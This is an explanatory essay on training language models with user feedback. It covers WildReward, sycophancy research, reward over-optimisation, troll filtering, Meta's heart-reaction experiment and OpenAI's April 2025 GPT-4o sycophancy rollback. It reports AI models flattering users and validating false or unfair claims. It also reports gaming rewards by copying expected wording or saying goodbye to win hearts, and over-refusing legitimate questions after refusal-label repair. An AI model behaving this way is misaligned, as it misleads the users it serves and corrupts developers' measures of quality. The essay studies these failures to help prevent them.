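### How WildReward turns reactions into scores

Peng and colleagues had to deal with unfair complaints when they built WildReward, the reward model they trained on public ChatGPT conversations and released in February 2026. They prepared the data in four steps:

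1. The language model gpt-oss-120b reads the user's next message and assigns one of five levels of satisfaction: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Its instructions are to choose neutral unless the evidence is strong.
2. A script looks for hidden approval. If a neutral message is close in meaning to a positive one within two turns of it, the response counts as positive. This added 12,310 examples and made the positive group 29% larger. The researchers checked 20 cases by hand and agreed with 90% of them.
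3. gpt-oss-120b goes back over the responses with negative labels. It decides whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both are true, the complaint no longer counts against the response. This repaired about 572 labels.
4. The researchers discard everything still labelled neutral, which leaves about 186,000 examples at four levels.

The four levels become the numbers 1 to 4, and the reward model learns them by ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each response, it estimates three probabilities: that the user's level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

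loss = −Σ [t(k) log P(y > k) + (1 − t(k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where t(k) is 1 if the labelled level is above k and 0 if not. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

The score is the expected level, between 1 and 4. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the user had corrected an error (level 2), the three terms of the loss are 0.11, 0.92 and 0.11, so training mainly lowers the second probability.

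These scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. But the method treats each complaint as a direct measure of the response's quality, so a complaint about a proper refusal enters the data at level 1 or 2 and lowers the scores of similar refusals.

### What 572 labels changed

To see what steps 2 and 3 contributed, Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward without them. They tested each version on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench. The last two columns show how often the model gave the higher score to a refusal when the request was harmful, and to a helpful answer when the request was harmless.

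| Data used | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Proper refusal preferred | Helpful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No search for hidden approval | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| No refusal check | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Neither | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the refusal check, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by a point or less. The 572 repaired labels make up only 0.3% of the data.

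The repaired labels matter so much because the data contain few other refusals. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of responses in WildChat, which Peng and colleagues used, were refusals. If that rate holds for the 186,000 examples, they include fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the repaired labels could cover a third of those or more. The other refusals are unlikely to have high labels, since people rarely thank a chatbot for turning them down. Without the repair, almost every refusal would carry a low label, and the reward model couldn't learn from the data that some refusals are right. The same number of wrong labels on Python questions would have mattered far less, because thousands of other labels on those questions were correct.

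The last column moves the other way, falling from 97.0% without the check to 72.0% with it. A reward model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would get 0% on harmful requests and 100% on harmless ones, and the unrepaired model comes fairly close to that. A model that preferred refusals at a fixed rate, whatever the request, would have two scores that add up to 100. The actual scores add up to 125.5 without the check and 162.4 with it, so the repaired labels helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But they also raised the reward it gave to refusals in general, so it wrongly preferred a refusal on 28% of harmless prompts instead of 3%. A policy trained on the repaired model would probably refuse more legitimate questions.

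User feedback can't determine where to draw this line, because users dislike refusals whether their requests are harmful or harmless. In step 3, gpt-oss-120b's assessment of harm takes precedence over the user's feedback. A developer who relied only on user feedback would get something like the unrepaired model, and Meta did find that a reward based on users' reactions penalised refusals.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The search for hidden approval has nothing to do with refusals, yet leaving it out also cut accuracy on harmful requests by 22 points. Leaving out both steps lowered accuracy less than leaving out the refusal check alone. Accuracy on refusals evidently shifts a lot with small changes to the data, which is a reason to measure it after every round of training.

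### Agreement and accuracy

A developer can tell from the text whether a model refused, but it is much harder to tell whether a user rejected an answer because it was wrong or because it was unwelcome.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that people reward agreement. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, then measured which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, although no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness.

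"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Unlike many users who reject a correction, the crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

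Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who had a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

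Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. After the live chat, those who had talked to the endorsing model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. A feedback button collects the same kind of judgement as these quality ratings. A developer who trained on such judgements would reward endorsement, which in the first two experiments meant endorsing people the forum had judged at fault. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

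The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they don't show how people would rate a tactful correction. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault.

In real preference data, people favour agreeable responses less strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

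| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The gap between them was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues reject the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

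Their results are less reassuring for deployment data. Chatbot Arena is the closest to such data because its visitors judge answers to their own questions. These visitors favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid. The gap there also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. However, the two responses usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

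### From a lean in the labels to a lean in the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased labels make a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Some possible responses agree with it and others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can show the reward model which kind to favour. Let P be the probability that people prefer the agreeing response in such a pair. With unlimited data, and if the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the reward model gives agreeing responses the higher average score exactly when

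average of log(P / (1 − P)) > 0

The strength of people's preferences matters here as well as their direction, so a few falsehoods that almost nobody will accept can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose people prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

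Shapira and colleagues then checked public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses from another model and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on whether agreement or correction scores higher on a given prompt.

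They also conjecture, without testing it, that the lean is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, as they usually do in deployment.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If every agreeing response scores 1.2 and every correcting one 0.2, λ is 1.0, which cancels the difference. When scores vary, the highest ones dominate the averages, so a few very high-scoring flattering answers can call for a large penalty.

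Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the model's policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use it, a developer has to know which beliefs are false. The developer can check claims about the shop against its written policy, but has no such document for checking someone's account of a quarrel with their sister.

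### Complaints that apply to one person

Some reasonable complaints shouldn't count against the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If the developer records this as a rejection, the reward model learns to give good recipes lower scores for not meeting a requirement the user hadn't yet stated.

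Gemini 3 Flash classified each complaint in a set of real conversations by whether it should apply to every future user with the same question. Only 47.9% of the complaints met this criterion. A human reviewer checked 165 of the classifications and found 86.1% of them correct.

Language models can make this kind of check, and the refusal check, by reading the conversation. A developer might go further and ask a second model to judge which of two answers is better, then ignore any complaint that the judge doesn't support. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a serious weakness in such judges. They had a model revise criticised answers twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it, and selected the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions and could call a tie.

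| Who wrote the revisions | Judge chose the fixed answer, errors planted by the researchers | Judge chose the fixed answer, real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 80.9% | 54% |

The figures for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. A language model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed poorly with human annotators on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). But even with planted errors, the judge failed to choose the fixed answer in almost half of the cases where the stronger model had written both answers.

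A likely reason is that models judge less accurately on problems they can't solve alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could repair without help, and 72.2% on errors it could repair only with the feedback. A second judge is therefore least reliable on the complaints a developer most wants to keep, which are those containing something only the user knew.

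It may be better to use a second judge only when the reward model gives the two answers similar scores. On RM-Bench's middle level, WildReward was right 87% of the time when its scores for the two answers differed by more than 0.2, as they did for about half of the pairs. Peng and colleagues suggest passing the uncertain pairs to a stronger model or a person.

### Length, lists and jargon

A correct answer can also lose because it looks plain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. All four models were trained on the same conventional preference data.

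The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Lists were the smaller problem because people liked them too. The models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Reward models and language models used as judges disagreed with people 39.4% of the time on average across the five features.

Part of the bias comes from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models exaggerated such preferences. On the rewritten pairs, people mildly tended to reject the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and being preferred), while the models clearly tended to prefer it (+0.36).

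Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. Overall performance on RewardBench held up.

WildReward suggests that user feedback is less vulnerable to these biases. RM-Bench has an easy level, where the right answer has the more appealing style, and a hard level, where the wrong answer does.

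| Benchmark | WildReward, 4 billion parameters | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of eight conventional reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.6 | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 82.0 | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 77.0 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 68.6 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 61.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 |

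The larger WildReward model lost 13.8 points between the easy and hard levels, while the strongest conventional model on RewardBench, with 70 billion parameters, lost 38.1. Peng and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to users complaining about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, since someone who runs faulty code sees it fail however well the answer was laid out.

Two other explanations are possible. WildReward started from Qwen3, which is newer than the models that the other reward models started from. Also, when a user's message was unclear, the labelling prompt let gpt-oss-120b assign a level based on its own assessment of the response, so some labels may not reflect the user's judgement. Training Qwen3 on conventional pairs would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include such a model.

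WildReward's scores are at least useful in training. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on new responses that WildReward had ranked, and the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With rankings from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, the average reached 60.4.

### Dishonest feedback

Some people deliberately give false feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, can change a model's answers to all users, including on matters of fact. Developers therefore need some way to judge the people who give feedback as well as the feedback.

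In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of doing this. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from 200 labelled examples, about ten from each simulated user. In most tests, half of the users were "trolls". To find them, they trained models on part of the data, predicted the labels of the rest, and checked where users' labels differed from the predictions. They could then remove the suspect labels, remove every label from users who disagreed too often, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate.

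| Filter | Trolls who give wrong labels 80% of the time | Trolls who send only unsafe messages and call them safe | No trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| Suspect labels removed | 19% | 31% | 5% |
| Suspect users removed | 23% | 38% | 6% |
| Both removed | 12% | 28% | 5% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Looking at users as well as labels brought the error close to the best possible against ordinary trolls, and did little harm when there were no trolls. Against the second kind of troll, every filter in the table except perfect removal made the results worse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult messages these trolls sent, so the predictions did not reliably identify who was lying.

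A gentler method gives each example a trust score:

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where f is the probability that the prediction model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.5, a doubtful label with an f of 0.4 scores 0.65 if it comes from a user whose average is 0.9, and 0.3 if the average is 0.2. Ju and colleagues drop examples below a threshold. The error was 15% with ordinary trolls and 4% without any. On 527 messages from the public BlenderBot 3 website, a version of this method found poor-quality messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

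All of these filters treat disagreement as a sign of bad faith. The first operator to hear that the refund period has changed will disagree with the model and with every colleague, so a filter may discard that operator's correct labels. A developer could have someone read a sample of the discarded feedback before excluding it from training.

Collecting feedback from more people also limits how much any one of them can influence the reward model, which may partly explain why WildReward did better with ten times as many users and the same amount of data. It reduces the effect of individual tastes and isolated trolls, but it doesn't remove a bias that most users share, such as a dislike of being refused or corrected. Someone who controls many accounts can also get around the limit.

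## Adding user approval to other rewards

No filter can remove a preference that most users share, so developers usually combine a reward learned from users with rewards from other sources. A helpfulness score might come from paid annotators, a correctness score from checking claims against a document, and a safety score from a classifier trained on harmful requests. In the simplest combination, the developer gives each score a weight and adds them up:

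total = 0.4 × helpfulness + 0.3 × correctness + 0.3 × safety + w × approval

Suppose a customer asks the shop when a refund will arrive. The model can write an honest reply, which gives the 30 days, or a soothing reply, "We're on it, and you'll have your money very soon!"

| Score | Honest reply | Soothing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 1.0 | 1.0 |
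| Approval | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Without approval, the honest reply scores 0.88 and the other reply scores 0.74. The next table shows the effect of raising w. The last column gives the probability of the honest reply under the best policy. It assumes that these are the only two possible replies, that the reference policy gives them equal probability, and that the KL penalty β is 0.1.

| Weight on approval | Honest total | Soothing total | Probability of the honest reply |
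|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 33% |

The other three weights stay fixed and give the honest reply a lead of 0.14. Approval gives the soothing reply a lead of 0.7 × w, so the soothing reply has the higher total once w passes 0.2. The policy changes well before that. At a weight of 0.1, the honest reply still has the higher total, but the model writes it 67% of the time instead of 80%. A developer who only checks which reply scores higher would not notice this change.

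The KL penalty also creates a tradeoff between the rewards, because changes that raise approval move the policy away from the reference model and leave less room for changes that raise correctness.

A reward's influence depends on both its weight and the spread of its scores. Safety has a weight of 0.3 here but no influence, because both replies score 1.0. If the two approval scores were 0.50 and 0.52, approval would have little influence even with a weight of 1. Developers can rescale the scores to give each reward the same spread, but this is risky when one reward comes from noisy labels. Noise shrinks the gaps between scores, and widening them again also enlarges the errors.

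### Over-optimisation

A model can keep raising its score on a flawed reward after its answers have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

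They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. True quality, measured from a starting value of zero, then followed these formulas:

best-of-n: quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × log d)

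The constants a and b come from fitting the data. Roughly, a is how fast quality rises at first and b is how fast the gains shrink. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a / 2b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Quality is 1.0 there, 0.75 at d = 3, and zero at d = 4, while the reward model's score continues to rise. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula for quality under reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

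Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A small company with a few hundred rejections should therefore doubt that its reward model has learned anything.

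The KL penalty did not improve quality at any given KL distance. It made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error can't easily explain why quality falls. If the measured score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, quality rises by half a point on average for every point the score gains, and never drops. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or errors that grow as the model produces more unfamiliar responses.

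### What later work adds

Developers who use DPO also face over-optimisation, even though they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

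Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as choosing among responses whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain in quality can't exceed

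σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A policy that stays close to the reference can't be very selective, which gives the limit with K. The limit with M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may only exploit the reward model's errors.

This gives developers a rule for how far to train. If p is 1% and M is 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6. Doubling the data raises the logarithm by 0.69. The permitted divergence can then rise by about the same amount, but the limit on the gain rises by only about 4%. Returns from more labels therefore diminish quickly, even though deployment logs can supply very large numbers of them.

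Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the value of n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest true quality. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these values, while M itself explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula, although the square root fit better for the larger models. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

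But those reversals were random, and more labels wouldn't correct a liking for flattery that most users share. The developer also has no score for true quality, so it can't find the peak as the researchers did.

The effect of optimisation on true quality depends on whether the reward's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every response correctly, so picking the best of more responses does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that quality doesn't always rise and then fall. They identified conditions under which it improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The 2026 paper also describes a case in which a prompt change raised a model's score for matching reference reasons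 from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons isn't a reliable guide to these errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), on validation tests, reward models that write out their reasoning consistently beat those that only give a verdict, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a policy against these models.

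### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The most detailed public test of a user reward in a real product comes from Meta. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a response from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, then added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The experiment used hearts, which are praise, but it is also relevant to rejections. The reward model learns from single responses with a yes-or-no label, so a developer could replace "received a heart" with "received no thumbs-down" without changing the method. Either way, the language model learns to win approval. Han and colleagues also considered thumbs-down as a signal. They examined how users' reactions on their first day related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts they had sent. Users whose share of thumbs-down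 was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 8% higher odds for hearts. If half of one group of users stayed, about 48% would be expected to stay in an otherwise similar group whose share of thumbs-down was 10 points higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that preventing a thumbs-down keeps a user.

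Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers raised that share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They counted all the other responses as negative, although most had drawn no reaction. The reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, took up to ten turns of conversation before each response as input. Given one response with a heart and one without, it would score the first higher about 85% of the time.

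The reward model also predicted the behaviour of whole groups of users. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn heart reactions, and had the model score their answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it often gave its highest scores to warm farewells.

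The researchers tried filtering out the examples that had taught the user approval model to penalise proper refusals. This helped only slightly, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

They then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All of them gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest on that prompt's reward. This differs from the refund example, which added up the scores for each response. The rewards still competed, because all three sets of prompts were used to train the same model.

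Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
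| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is greater. The smaller gain may therefore not be distinguishable from chance, though the larger one is convincing.

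The reward model overestimated both gains. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, compared with 9.7% and 28% for the hearts themselves.

Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores have no natural zero. The differences between scores are more meaningful. If the gap is the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that an annotator would prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time for a gap of 0.25, and about 52% for a gap of 0.07. The loss at the higher weight is noticeable but not dramatic.

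The chatbot's tone changed most. Its answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, with almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

It also began to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In one conversation, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with the highest weight said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

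Han and colleagues saw this repetition only at a weight of 0.3, and judged 0.1 to be a healthy balance. But more than half of the increase in "bye" had already happened at 0.1, as had the drop in follow-up questions and the rise in safety violations. Counting words and questions revealed the habit before it became absurd enough to stand out in sample conversations.

For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of trading the two off against each other. In the refund example, a developer could count approval only when the correctness score is at least 0.8, so the soothing reply would lose however heavily approval was weighted. This depends on the correctness reward detecting the problem, and users may approve of replies with faults that no other reward measures.

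### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had such a fault after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its default model at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also noted that memory can worsen sycophancy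 in some cases.

The account is consistent with the refund example, in which a new term outweighs the old ones even though their weights don't change. But OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights or a version of the model trained without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

OpenAI ran several checks before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
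|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, along with questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

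None of these checks measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's written rules for its models. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that work part of its release process. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, add details from inside the company. Engineers had produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred one, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These details are hard to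 reconcile with OpenAI's own account that sycophancy wasn't "explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, unless the phrase refers to a formal checklist. The article is also more definite than OpenAI in blaming the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

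OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and explain its updates more fully. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to training techniques and system prompts. OpenAI did not commit in either statement to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

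### Why the A/B test didn't catch it

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It is a good way to find out which version people prefer. Whether that version is better is a different matter when people like something that is bad for them. The result of such a test is

change in approval = change in quality + change in appeal

where appeal stands for whatever users like apart from quality. If an update lowers quality by 1 and raises appeal by 3, the test shows an improvement of 2. Testing it on a hundred times as many users makes the estimate ten times as precise, but the estimate is still 2.

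Training on thumbs ratings makes the problem worse, because the test then measures the same thing as the reward. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will also do well on a test scored by approval. Launching the candidate with the best ratings adds to the problem. This is a kind of best-of-n sampling on whole models, and it can favour the most flattering one even if thumbs ratings weren't used in training.

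User ratings can also miss problems that customers discover after a test ends. Suppose the shop tests two models for a week, and one of them wrongly tells customers that their money will arrive very soon. Its replies get fewer thumbs-down that week. The customers find out about the mistake weeks later, and their complaints go to whichever model the shop is using by then. Counting returning users doesn't solve the problem, because flattery can bring people back. In the *Times* account, HH also did better on daily returns.

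Users may have approved of HH's flattery on average, even though the public objected once everyone had the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and average approval can rise while a minority strongly objects. People may also enjoy flattery in their own conversations but find it ridiculous in a screenshot of someone else's. One widely mocked reply said that a café serving soggy cereal had potential.

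An A/B test can catch sycophancy if the developer judges the result by something other than user approval. The developer can randomly sample responses to real users from each group and have a person or a model grade them for sycophancy, so that flattery doesn't count as a success just because users like it.

### Tests and rewards since the rollback

OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI graded responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of the main model's responses was 69% lower than in GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

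These are large improvements, and the live results make it unlikely that the model only learned to pass a fixed test. However, a sycophancy grade is also an imperfect reward. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

OpenAI still used user feedback in GPT-5 to train its router, the component that chose which model would answer each request. The router was trained continuously on signals that included users switching models, their preferences between responses and measured correctness. A user who switches models may be rejecting the router's choice. Since the router doesn't write the responses, training it on rejections creates fewer opportunities for flattery.

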